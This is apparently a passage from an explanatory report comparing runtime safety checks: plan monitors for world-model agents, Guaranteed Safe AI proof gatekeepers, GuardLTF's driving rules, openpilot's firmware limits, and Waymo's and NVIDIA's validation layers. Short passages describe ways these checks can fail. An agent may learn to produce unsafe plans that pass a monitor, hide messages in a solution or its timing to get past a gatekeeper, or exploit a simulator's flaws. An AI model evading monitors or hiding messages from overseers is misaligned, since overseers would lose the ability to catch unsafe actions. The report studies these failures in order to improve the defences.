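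The post argues that such an agent would be easier to check than a network that turns observations directly into actions, because the agent makes an explicit plan and the world model predicts where it leads. If people could read the predicted states, a monitor could check them before the agent acts and block any plan whose predicted states include a catastrophe.

One objection, raised in a reply, is that the world model would still be "a big old pile of vectors". But it would at least be clear that the agent made each choice because it predicted a state with a low cost. This is an advantage only if the state includes the hazard. In the maze experiment, the planner's latent state left out the block, so inspecting the plan could not have revealed it.

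The post also concedes that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the checks and avoid them. This would not require any wish to deceive. If developers retrain the agent whenever a monitor rejects its plan, training favours plans that pass, including unsafe ones that the monitor misclassifies. A stronger search finds more of these unsafe plans.

According to the post, the transparent structure still gives the defender a big advantage. One commenter is also moderately optimistic that a world model can remain a pure predictor instead of pursuing goals. Much depends on how developers train the modules. Meta AI's summary assumes that training signals can pass between them, and the post warns that the world model might then start learning to choose actions as well as make predictions.

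In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that LeCun's design could lead to controllable and kind AI only if someone solves a hard open problem with its hard-wired cost module. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture in response. Inspecting plans does not avoid the problem, because the inspector also needs a definition of catastrophe.

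### Guaranteed Safe AI: a proof before each action

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want stronger evidence than a learned verdict. Their framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

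Steve Omohundro, a co-author, describes a "gatekeeper" that would apply this at run time. The AI system submits a solution with a proof that the solution is safe. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and releases the solution only if the proof is valid. As with Sha's sorting program, it doesn't matter how untrustworthy or complicated the source of the solution is.

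The guarantee can be a limit on probability. Suppose the specification allows a 1% risk of overheating, and engineers cannot decide between three world models that estimate the risk of a proposed action at 0.2%, 0.5% and 2%. A cautious verifier requires the limit to hold in all three models, so it rejects the action.

SeerGuard has a rough counterpart to each part: a description of the next screen, a list of risk categories and a verdict. But a single network produces both the description and the verdict, and it gives no proof that either is correct.

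### The dispute over the world model

Most critics doubt that the world model can be accurate enough, though they accept that computers can check proofs. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees about its software but none about the landing.

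Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. Proving that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees may be enough to keep it from overheating, without predicting the exact value. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell might be enough to show that it cannot infect people, without simulating a whole body.

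Ammann acknowledges that the virus test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Its vagueness replaces possible missed hazards with false refusals. Whether it would allow enough useful actions is an empirical question. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework took shape, thinks even the biology is out of reach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares it to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

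Forum critics also ask how capable the world model has to be. To decide whether a piece of code contains an unknown security flaw, for example, it might need to analyze code nearly as well as the AI that wrote it. Defenders reply that it only has to predict what the specification mentions. The rules of chess are far easier to model than good play, and a verifier given only the rules could still prove that a chess program won't lose within a given number of moves. This reply is convincing for chess, where the rules fully describe the environment, but weaker for code, where most of the task is finding the flaw.

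An agent that anticipates the check could also submit a solution that meets the specification but carries a hidden message in its details. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A less strict version would limit the system's freedom to choose among solutions. One commenter points out that response time or energy use could still carry a message. Most practical tasks, such as designing a bridge, also have more than one correct answer.

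Ammann suggests handling errors in the world model with a monitor that compares predictions with observations and switches to a backup controller when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes this idea but replies that the monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That goes too far, since a proof can be valid for a model that later turns out to be wrong. He also objects, more convincingly, that advocates stress closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but the dangers of highly capable AI when they argue for the framework's importance. Ammann does limit the claim, saying that the method suits power grids and supply chains but is unpromising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

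### What has been built since

Hatfield-Dodds called the framework "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The largest attempt at a demonstration is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its aims in 2024 were to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

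The programme has since changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA explains that it cancelled a strand to develop specialised AI for this work because general models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann reports that the £18 million for that strand went to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

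This partly answers the critics who said AI would not help soon enough, at least for writing proofs. It is a weaker answer to the objection about world models. Ammann notes that once machines write and check the proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. Software is a sensible place to start because its rules are much better known than those of biology.

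LeCun's design is also at an early stage. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* reports that his company, AMI Labs, launched in January 2026 to build world models. In his April 2026 slides, LeCun says the company's agents already search for actions with a world model, but he presents the complete architecture, with its guardrails, as a long-term vision. The later applications in ARIA's plan include a Simplex-style system whose parts have a joint safety certificate.

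## GuardLTF: driving rules placed after a frozen neural planner

Driving researchers have measured, rule by rule, what a hand-written layer adds to a learned planner, while guardrails for general AI are mostly still plans. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) describes GuardLTF, which won one of the two tracks of a 2026 driving competition. Its proposal model is Latent TransFuser (LTF), a public neural planner trained to imitate recorded human driving. LTF has no world model at run time, so it proposes a path without predicting what would follow from it. The team froze LTF's weights and added a second network that can redraw the path, along with rules that can hold, release, stop or redirect the car. An engineer can read these rules as easily as a small decision tree.

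### The competition

NVIDIA ran the *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) with the groups KE:SAI and HKU. In its nuPlan track, each scene starts with a replay of a recorded human drive, and the planner then controls the car for five seconds. The simulator renders the camera's view from wherever the car goes. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car.

A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than 4 m to either side of the human driver's path. Otherwise the score is min(*p*/0.8, 1), where *p* is the car's progress as a share of the human's. A car that gets 60% as far as the human scores 0.75. Shu and colleagues call a scene an incident if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

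### One replan, from camera to steering

GuardLTF makes a new plan every half second, so ten times per scene:

1. LTF receives two front-camera frames taken one second apart, the car's speed and points along the route. It turns them into features, the network's internal description of the scene.
2. From these features, LTF predicts a map of the surroundings seen from above, showing road and vehicles.
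3. A gate chooses which of two decoders will turn the features into a trajectory. LTF's own decoder produces the "nominal" plan, which covers 6.4 seconds. The added boundary decoder produces a "refined" plan that keeps further from the road edge. A moving car normally gets the refined plan. It gets the nominal one on the first replan, at high speed, and for a short time after the map shows a vehicle close to the planned path.
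4. If the car is moving, the rules compare the plan with the map. When the car is closing fast on a vehicle ahead, or the plan runs through another road user, they shorten the plan so that the car stops in time. When the plan leaves the predicted road, they replace it with the closest plan that stays on it.
5. If the car is standing, the rules hold it. They release it once LTF's plan accelerates and the vehicle ahead has moved away. If the map shows no vehicle ahead, or only a distant one, the car may creep forward by up to 3.5 m.
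6. A controller steers the car along the resulting plan until the next replan.

The car creeps only if a separate small camera network detects at least 8 m of free road at every replan. The creep is 3.5 m, so the car never creeps onto road that the network has not detected as free. In tests on frames from standing cars, the network wrongly detected free road in 3 of 1,334 frames with a vehicle within 5 m. It correctly detected free road in 82% of the 863 frames with no vehicle within 10 m.

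The whole cycle usually takes less than 65 milliseconds, or just under 90 when the creep network runs. The competition's target was 100.

### What each layer contributed

Four of the rules need neither the boundary decoder nor the creep network: hold, release, stop for traffic, and return to the predicted road. The table covers 3,625 validation scenes, starting with these basic rules and adding the other parts one after another.

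| Version | Incidents | At-fault collisions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF alone | 103 | 11 | 0.936 |
| With the basic rules | 90 | 10 | 0.924 |
| + early boundary decoder | 57 | 7 | 0.933 |
| + rules for following a vehicle | 58 | 7 | 0.934 |
| + creep and faster rolling starts | 58 | 7 | 0.953 |
| + final boundary decoder (full GuardLTF) | 45 | 7 | 0.957 |

The basic rules removed 13 incidents but lowered the mean score. Over 3,625 scenes, the drop adds up to about 44 perfect scores, so the rules must have lost far more points through reduced progress than they gained through safety. The car falls behind whenever the rules keep it stopped and the human driver sets off, which would be called a false refusal in the terms used for other monitors.

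It is hard to judge from two camera frames when to set off. In 180 of 201 standing starts in Las Vegas, LTF's plan accelerated before the human driver did. The team looked for a better cue in 25,057 recorded moments with a standing car and found none. Even with no red light on the route and no vehicle within 15 m, the driver stayed still for the next 5.5 seconds about half the time. The team therefore limited the harm from a wrong guess by allowing a short creep. In 541 scenes that began with the car held, this raised the mean score from 0.539 to 0.686, and no scene scored lower.

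Most of the drop from 90 incidents to 45 came from the boundary decoder, which changes the proposal before the rules check it. The drop from 90 to 57 also includes the effect of six small rule changes, each prompted by particular incidents. These changes removed 10 incidents on the scenes that prompted them, but none of the 25 incidents on 1,791 other scenes. Patching a rule set after each incident can evidently produce rules that fit only the incidents already seen.

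The last step, from 58 to 45, may also overstate the improvement, because the team used the validation scenes to choose between designs. On 1,214 other scenes that neither decoder had trained on, the final decoder had 16 incidents, compared with 12 for the early one.

Shu and colleagues report that the full system's mean score is 0.021 higher than LTF's, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.028. They give no interval for the 0.012 drop with the basic rules alone. That drop could be partly chance, because the scenes come from only 21 recording sessions and an interval as wide as some of the others would include zero.

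### Road edges missing from the map

Nearly all of LTF's incidents were road exits, and in most of them the planned path crossed the road edge by a few decimetres. The planner's map usually still showed road at those places, so a rule that compares the plan with the map cannot detect the exit. The guard that returns plans to the predicted road acted in only 27 of 113 exits.

This is a common-mode failure, because the plan and the map come from the same features. A stricter threshold would help only where the map's road prediction is uncertain. Lidar, which many commercial robotaxis carry, might detect a kerb that the camera network misses.

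Not every exit was clearly bad driving, though. Of the 69 exits that remained with the early boundary decoder, 11 began on the path the human had driven, and another 32 began within 0.7 m of it. Some of these 43 may reflect an error in the recorded map or a human driver who cut a corner.

The team trained the decoder to keep its plans a safe distance from the road edge. For each step of a planned trajectory, let *d* be the distance in metres from the car's outline to the road edge, negative if the car is over it. The training penalty is max(0, 0.15 − *d*). A step 5 cm inside the edge has a penalty of 0.10, a step 10 cm over it has a penalty of 0.25, and a step at least 15 cm inside has none. Other terms keep the plan close to LTF's original and away from other road users. The true road edge comes from a detailed map that the decoder needs only during training.

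The early decoder produced at least half of the replans in 2,618 of the development scenes. In those scenes, road exits fell from 101 to 42, and the typical sideways shift was only 11 cm.

The decoder can avoid edges that the map misses, even though both use the same features. The features may contain more about the edge than the map shows, or the decoder may have learned to keep a little further from the side of the road. The second explanation is probably at least part of the answer, since a heavier penalty also shifted plans that needed no correction, in some cases by about 20 cm. Keeping further from the side helps against shallow exits, but it would not help with an obstacle in the middle of the lane that the features had left out, as the maze planner's latent state left out the block.

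Moving the car sideways can also cause a different accident. An earlier version of the decoder without a gate raised at-fault collisions from 5 to 9 in 1,198 scenes, so GuardLTF returns to the nominal plan near other vehicles.

A better planner might need fewer corrections. In *ARGUS*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy on five million hours of simulated traffic in which copies of the policy drove most of the vehicles. They report that it beat every other camera-based planner in their comparison, by 4.9 points out of 100 on the nuPlan track.

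### A different result on the hidden test

The competition ranked entries on 1,000 scenes the teams never saw. The ranking score in the last column comes from a statistical model fitted to all entries together.

| Version | Mean score | Distance per incident | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF alone | 0.9205 | 0.83 km | 2444 |
| Hold, release and road guard only (the winner) | 0.9693 | 1.77 km | 2573 |
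| All four basic rules | 0.9711 | 1.96 km | 2548 |
| With the early decoder and following rules | 0.9751 | 3.55 km | 2552 |
| Full GuardLTF | 0.9763 | 2.28 km | 2535 |

Here the basic rules account for about nine-tenths of the gain in mean score, although they lowered the score on the validation scenes. Shu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The most likely reason is that the two sets of scenes have a different mix of starts. Keeping the car stopped helps when the human driver also stays stopped, because leaving early can take the car away from the human's path, but it hurts when the human drives off.

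The distances fit this explanation. On the validation scenes, the car covered about 23 m per scene. If the hidden scenes are similar, the basic rules prevented about 16 incidents in 1,000 scenes, which could add at most 0.016 to the mean score. The mean score rose by 0.051, so most of the gain would have come from scenes without an incident. The validation result is therefore the better measure of how the rules affect safety, and neither result can be used to predict how much they would reduce progress on other roads.

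The gain also depends on the baseline. The organisers' own best entry with LTF scored 0.9437 on the same test, and the basic rules improve on that score by 0.027, about half as much.

The test is also too imprecise to rank the four GuardLTF versions reliably. Their ranking scores differ by 38 points, while the 95% intervals are about 300 points wide. An interval of that width centred on the winning score would even include the score of LTF alone. By the same estimate of 23 m per scene, the gap between 3.55 km and 2.28 km per incident is roughly the difference between six incidents and ten. The version with the fewest parts ranked first, which favours simple rules but doesn't show that the other parts are useless.

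### Rules are as good as the perception behind them

Rules can drive well when they have good information. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-Based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat the best learned planners in closed-loop tests on nuPlan. The planners in those tests received the positions of roads and vehicles as data, whereas GuardLTF's rules have to rely on what a network infers from a camera.

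*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an entry in the competition's other track, has the same weakness by design. Its planner scores 8,192 stored trajectories, and a gate ranks a trajectory lower if the car would leave the predicted road within four seconds or overlap a detected object within one second. The road map and the detections come from the same features as most of the planner's scoring, and the team acknowledges that a trajectory can pass the gate when the network fails to detect an object. If fewer than 256 trajectories pass, the best of the rejected ones fill the remaining places, so the gate cannot stop the car when every option is bad. The team reports no test without the gate, so the gate's effect is unknown.

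A rule can be effective even when it shares a network with the planner. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the driving model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and came third in the same track as AXE. Their rules limit the car's speed according to the model's estimate of the vehicle ahead. Removing this limit raised at-fault front collisions from 15 to 76 in 433 scenes. The estimate comes from the same network as the planned path, but that network learned from a lot of real driving in which following other cars was a central task. A vehicle straight ahead is also much easier to see than the exact edge of a road. The comparison overstates how much such a rule would help a planner that already brakes well, because the team's closed-loop training gave the model no targets for slowing down.

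### Hazards outside the rules

The map that GuardLTF's rules use does not include cyclists, so the rules cannot stop the car for one. LTF might still avoid a cyclist that appears in the camera image, but the rules add no protection.

Holding the car can be dangerous. The vehicle behind ran into the held car in 76 scenes before the team added the creep, and in 39 afterward. The incident counts include few of these crashes because they cover only collisions that are the car's own fault. The simulator exaggerates the danger because replayed vehicles can't brake, but a car that stands still when other drivers expect it to move is also a hazard on real roads.

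GuardLTF's thresholds are tuned for one simulator, one planner and replanning every half second. The test scenes are also too short to show the rules' longer-term effects. A car that waits five seconds loses a little progress in the test, but on a real road the same rule might block a junction for minutes.

GuardLTF also handles its own faults differently from a Simplex system. If one of its rule modules raises an internal error, the car carries out the unchecked plan, whereas Black-Box Simplex continues with the last plan that passed the check. A real car would need a fallback like this, because a fault in GuardLTF's rules removes the protection without slowing the car.

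## openpilot: firmware limits on a policy trained in a world model

Unlike GuardLTF's rules, the last check in openpilot runs on a separate microcontroller, so a fault in the driving software doesn't switch it off. comma.ai makes openpilot, whose driving model Gao, Liu and colleagues adapted for the competition. openpilot runs on a device that owners connect to their own cars, where it replaces the built-in lane keeping and cruise control. It is a level 2 system, which means it steers and controls speed while a person remains responsible for the driving.

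openpilot 0.11 came out on 17 March 2026, according to the online summary *comma.ai openpilot*. In *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai calls this version the first robotics agent to reach real users after training entirely in a learned simulation. That description fits the part of the policy that chooses actions, but a separate network that turns camera images into features apparently still learns from recorded driving.

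The world model in this design trains the policy but does not check its commands on the road.

### A teacher that knows the future

A policy that only imitates recordings never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, therefore let the policy drive in a simulation built from real recordings:

1. A world model learns from one-minute recordings of human driving. It receives two seconds of past images and car positions, one second of images and positions from later in the same recording, and the car's next position. From these it learns to generate the next image.
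2. The model also learns to predict the path from the car's current position to the later one. In this role it is called the plan model.
3. During policy training, the policy looks at the simulated images and chooses how sharply to turn and how much to accelerate. A vehicle model turns this choice into a new position, with effects such as wind and delayed steering.
4. The world model generates the view from the new position, five times per simulated second.
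5. The plan model supplies the action that would bring the car back to where the human driver ended up. The policy learns to predict this action without seeing the future images.

If the simulated car has drifted half a metre to the left, the plan model steers it back towards the lane, because the recording shows the car there a few seconds later. A model that saw only the past might continue along the wrong line. comma.ai's companion post to the paper (2025) explains that without this "anchoring" the world model has the same trouble recovering as an imitation policy.

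The paper's main world model has 500 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 minutes of driving. The one used for openpilot 0.11 has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes.

The world model uses images from the future, which makes it useful for teaching the policy but would make it a poor monitor. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated traffic light turns green because the later images require the car to get through. A model that assumes the recorded outcome can't judge whether a new action would prevent it. Future images also aren't available when the car is driving on a real road.

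The simulation also has measurable errors. When Goff and colleagues forced a sideways shift of half a metre in 1,500 simulated drives, the generated images showed the car moving in the right direction but not far enough. comma.ai reports that a change to the image generation in version 0.11 makes the model follow commands much more closely.

### Cheating with the simulator's flaws

comma.ai's earlier simulator estimated the depth of every point in a real image and redrew the scene from a slightly different position. This works badly for surfaces hidden in the original image and for lights at night. It also assumes that nothing else in the scene reacts to the car. To limit the errors, the team usually kept the simulated car within 4 m of its recorded position.

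The visual errors depend on how far the simulated car is from the human driver's path, and in which direction. A policy can therefore learn to steer by the smears in the image instead of by the road. It then steers back correctly in simulation, but real camera images don't have these smears. Goff and colleagues call this cheating, or shortcut learning.

Hein and colleagues saw neural policies exploit a world model's wrong predictions to earn more reward. openpilot's policy learns to copy the plan model's actions rather than maximise a reward, so the danger is instead that it learns to produce the right action for the wrong reason.

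The paper's remedy is to limit the image network's output to about 700 bits of information by adding random noise during training. Each output number can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + *S*) bits, where *S* is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. If *S* is 3, each number carries at most one bit, so 700 such numbers would reach the limit. The image network learns to predict lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, which probably leaves little room for traces of the simulator. The paper gives no results without the limit, so the limit's effect is unknown.

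For version 0.11, comma.ai argues that a policy won't cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator. This is a hypothesis, and size alone seems a weak safeguard. If the world model always blurred one side of the image when the car drifted left, even a small network could learn to use the blur.

The learned simulator has a clearer advantage in how far the simulated car can move from its recorded position. Speeding up or slowing down soon takes the car more than 4 m away, so the policy could learn little about choosing a speed in the old simulator. comma.ai reports that earlier models did not reliably hold a reasonable speed on the highway and that the new one does better.

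### Steering tests and two months on the road

Goff and colleagues compared three policies: one trained on recordings alone, one in the older simulator and one in the world model. They tested the policies in closed loop in MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator that none of them had trained in.

| Test | Recordings only | Older simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good position in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
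| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the smallest error on recorded drives was by far the worst when its own steering determined what it saw next. This is strong evidence for training in simulation. The results don't show that the learned simulator is better than the older one, because the policies trained in each did equally well.

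The team also gave the two simulator-trained policies to 500 users for about two months. The policy from the world model was in control for 52.5% of the distance over 40,026 trips, compared with 48.1% over 47,047 trips for the other. Drivers apparently found both useful, but the paper doesn't report data on crashes or emergency takeovers, so the figures are little help in judging safety. They also cover only steering, because a conventional cruise control set the speed.

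### The check on a separate chip

The check is a program written in C that runs on the panda, a microcontroller between openpilot's main computer and the car's internal network. Every command must pass through it. comma.ai's undated page *Safety* gives two main requirements:

- The driver must always be able to take back control at once, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button.
- The car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. For steering, comma.ai translates the industry standards it follows into 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a sideways movement of 1 m.

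The first requirement depends on a variable called *controls_allowed*. The panda starts in a silent mode that sends nothing, according to comma.ai's *opendbc* documentation. When the driver turns on cruise control, the variable becomes true and the panda lets control commands through. Pressing the brake immediately makes the variable false, and the panda stops passing on commands even if the main computer keeps sending them.

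*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated comma.ai post from an earlier hardware generation, describes the advantage of this arrangement: "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". Users can replace the driving model without changing the check. comma.ai bans people from its servers if they distribute modified versions that weaken the limits or the driver monitoring.

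As in Simplex, a small program limits a complicated, unverified one, but the panda has no backup controller. When it blocks a command, the driver has to take over, and the program doesn't calculate whether the driver still can. In a bend, doing nothing is safe only if somebody is ready to steer, although according to the post it is "always a safe option" in a level 2 system. A driverless car has nobody to hand control to, so companies such as Waymo and NVIDIA have to check whole trajectories.

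### Two steering commands on a Ford

The exact limits depend on the car. The ones below are for several Fords, including the Maverick pickup, and appear in comma.ai's *selfdrive.car.ford package* and in the firmware's tests. They predate version 0.11, so the current values may differ. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, so a curvature of 0.001 per metre is a gentle bend with a 1 km radius.

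| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.02 per metre (a 50 m radius) |
| Increase in curvature from one command to the next | 0.0002 at 5 m/s, falling to 0.0001 at 25 m/s and above |
| Difference from the car's measured curvature | 0.002, at speeds above 10 m/s |
| Acceleration | 2 m/s² |
| Braking | 3.5 m/s² |

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in a gentle left-hand bend. The last command was a curvature of 0.0010, and the car's measured curvature is 0.0009. The main computer could now send either of two commands:

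| Check | Command of 0.00108 | Command of 0.0050 |
|---|---|---|
| Is *controls_allowed* true? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the curvature at most 0.02? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the increase at most 0.0001? | Yes (0.00008) | No (0.0040) |
| Is it within 0.002 of the measured curvature? | Yes (0.00018) | No (0.0041) |
| Result | Sent to the car | Blocked |

The second command would produce a sideways acceleration of 4.5 m/s², nearly half the acceleration due to gravity. The command still passes the fixed limit of 0.02, which matters mainly at low speeds. On a highway, the other two limits protect the car.

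A proposal like this would not normally reach the panda, because the main software applies the same limits first and would reduce the command to 0.0011. A blocked command therefore usually points to a fault in the main software. The duplication doesn't protect against badly chosen limits, because both programs contain the same numbers.

The firmware limits give an attentive driver time to react, but permitted commands can still take the car out of its lane. If the main computer sent 20 commands a second, each with the largest permitted increase, the car could move 1 m sideways in about 1.5 seconds. A car in the middle of a typical lane has less than 1 m on either side.

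The limits also prevent some useful actions. A 50 m radius is too wide for an ordinary turn at a junction, and hard emergency braking needs much more than 3.5 m/s². If the policy correctly proposed an abrupt swerve around a child, the software would weaken it or the panda would block it. comma.ai accepts these false refusals because telling a justified swerve from a faulty one would require looking at the road.

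The check also depends on the car's sensors. If a speed reading were too low, the panda would allow faster steering changes than it should. On these Fords, it therefore compares two speed readings and sets *controls_allowed* to false if they differ by more than 2 m/s. It does the same when a sensor message is corrupted.

### Testing the safety code

A program that only compares numbers with limits is relatively easy to test. comma.ai checks the code against MISRA C, a set of rules for safety-related software, and runs separate tests for each supported type of car. One of the older Ford tests covers 14,520 combinations of steering values and settings and confirms that the code sends only the permitted ones.

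The tests must also run every line of the safety code. Because a test can run a line without detecting a wrong result, comma.ai also uses mutation testing, which deliberately introduces small errors, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and checks that at least one test then fails. For version 0.11, the company wrote its own mutation testing tool, which cut the running time from 45 minutes to 30 seconds. It also began testing mainly the values just inside and outside each limit, where a mistake in a comparison would show up.

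Before each release, comma.ai also tests the software on the actual hardware and in vehicles. All this is good evidence that the panda enforces its limits, but it can't show whether those limits are enough to keep people safe.

### A lorry standing in the lane

The panda receives no camera images, so it can't detect an obstacle. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the policy fails to recognise a stationary lorry 100 m ahead. The policy proposes to hold the speed and steer straight. Both commands are as gentle as possible, so the panda passes them.

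At the maximum permitted braking of 3.5 m/s², the car needs 89 m to stop. After less than half a second, openpilot could no longer avoid the collision by braking, even if it then detected the lorry. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 39 m, which leaves 2.4 seconds to notice the lorry and press the pedal.

Better perception reduces the number of such cases, but only by improving the proposal. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), comma.ai describes work on detecting stopped vehicles. Training for this task had ignored 78% of low-speed images, and the team reduced that share to 52%. The team then tested the new model in 25 simulated approaches to a stationary car.

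The car's own automatic emergency braking may also help, since its sensors monitor the road. On the Fords, the panda blocks any message that would disable this function. The only remaining check on the policy is the driver.

### Monitoring the driver

A second camera faces the driver, and a neural network estimates where the driver is looking. *Safety* calls an alert driver "necessary, but not sufficient". The claim that safety doesn't depend on a neural network is therefore too broad. It holds for the limits in the panda, but openpilot relies on a network to tell whether the driver is ready to take over.

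Qodo's *Testing Driver Monitoring System Behavior in OpenPilot*, which reproduces comma.ai's test code, shows that a distracted driver receives three increasingly urgent alerts. Looking back at the road clears the second alert, but moving out of the camera's view or touching the wheel while still looking away does not. After the third alert, the driver has to disengage the system.

If the camera finds no face or the network is too uncertain, the system instead checks whether the driver touches the controls. The tests feed in artificial results such as "distracted", so they check the sequence of alerts, not whether the network can recognise a distracted driver.

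When comma.ai introduced driver monitoring, a visual alert appeared after the driver had looked away for two seconds, and the car began to slow down after six, according to CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack* (2018). With those timings, a driver who looked away when the lorry was 100 m ahead would get the first alert with 0.4 seconds left to start braking, which is too late for most people. The monitor tracks only the driver, so it can't warn earlier when the road ahead is dangerous.

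Independent tests support using a camera to monitor the driver. The American motoring organisation AAA (2022) compared camera-based monitoring with systems that only sense hands on the steering wheel. When the driver looked down with both hands off the wheel, the camera-based systems gave an alert 50 seconds sooner on average. A car at 25 m/s covers 1.25 km in that time. Across all the tests, the share of time that drivers were engaged was about five times as high with cameras. These results don't measure how well openpilot's version works.

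Drivers also adapt to attention monitors. Fourteen people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot learned the sequence of its attention reminders over a month of observed driving. A driver who knows when the next alert is due can glance up just in time to clear it without being much readier to brake for a lorry.

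## Waymo and NVIDIA: checking layers in commercial self-driving

Unlike a car with openpilot, a robotaxi has no driver to take over when its check rejects a trajectory, so the car has to do something safe on its own. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and NVIDIA supplies chips and driving software to carmakers such as Mercedes-Benz. In both companies' systems, a large learned model proposes the path and a second system can override it. Neither company has published error rates for that second system, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from company posts, talks and demonstration drives.

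### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes how a trajectory comes about:

1. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects and a set of learned features.
2. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, adds hints about unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, it can prompt the car to turn around.
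3. A "World Decoder" takes in both. It predicts what other road users will do, draws a map, generates trajectories for the car and produces signals for validating them.
4. A separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the last step in more detail, as a separate, "AI-based" layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". It acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

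A check like this can be independent but still complex. A short formula shows whether a car can take a bend at a given speed, but traffic law has exceptions. For example, a police officer may wave cars through a red light, and a check based only on the light's colour would reject a correct proposal. To recognise the officer, the check needs much the same scene understanding as the proposal model. This is probably one reason the layer contains learned parts, though Waymo doesn't explain the choice.

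Waymo also hasn't disclosed exactly what inputs the layer uses. According to the December post, the model's lists of objects and road elements allow safety validation while the car is driving, and the trajectory decoder also produces validation signals. If the onboard layer relies on these, an object that the encoder misses will be absent from both the plan and the check, like the road edges missing from GuardLTF's map. Using three types of sensor makes such a miss less likely, because lidar can measure the shape of a dark object that a camera misses at night. But one encoder combines the data from all three, so an encoder error could still omit an object that a sensor recorded.

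The same concern applies to testing. Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving in road and simulation records, and warns that without it the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving system, the simulator and the Critic from one foundation model, so all three could share that model's blind spots.

Waymo also does not report how often the layer refuses a trajectory. The false-refusal rate has to be extremely low for the ride to be tolerable. If the layer checked ten trajectories a second and wrongly refused one in a million, each car would still intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. Waymo does not disclose what the car does after a refusal either. It might switch to another trajectory, brake in its lane or pull over, and each of these can be wrong in some traffic.

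### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two complete sets of driving software. One is an end-to-end model, a network trained to turn sensor data directly into a trajectory. The other is a "classical" stack with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that NVIDIA intended the system for US roads in 2026 and quotes the head of Mercedes-Benz calling it "a very sophisticated level two system", which means the driver remains responsible.

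Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, says end-to-end systems need extra safeguards because engineers can't verify them the traditional way, by checking each part and then how the parts fit together. The classical stack keeps intermediate results that an engineer can inspect, such as lanes, objects and traffic lights. It also uses neural networks. NVIDIA's safety report describes driving software that runs more than 20 of them at once.

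The end-to-end model belongs to the Alpamayo family. It learned partly from human driving and partly from scenes generated by Cosmos, NVIDIA's world model. As with openpilot, the world model helps train the policy, and NVIDIA doesn't describe using it to check trajectories on the road.

In a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said that both stacks run at the same time and that a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them. If the evaluator determines that Alpamayo can handle the situation confidently and safely, Alpamayo drives. Otherwise, control goes to the classical stack. A product brief from NVIDIA (2025) shows the same two outcomes, with the controller receiving either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan".

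### What happens when the stacks disagree

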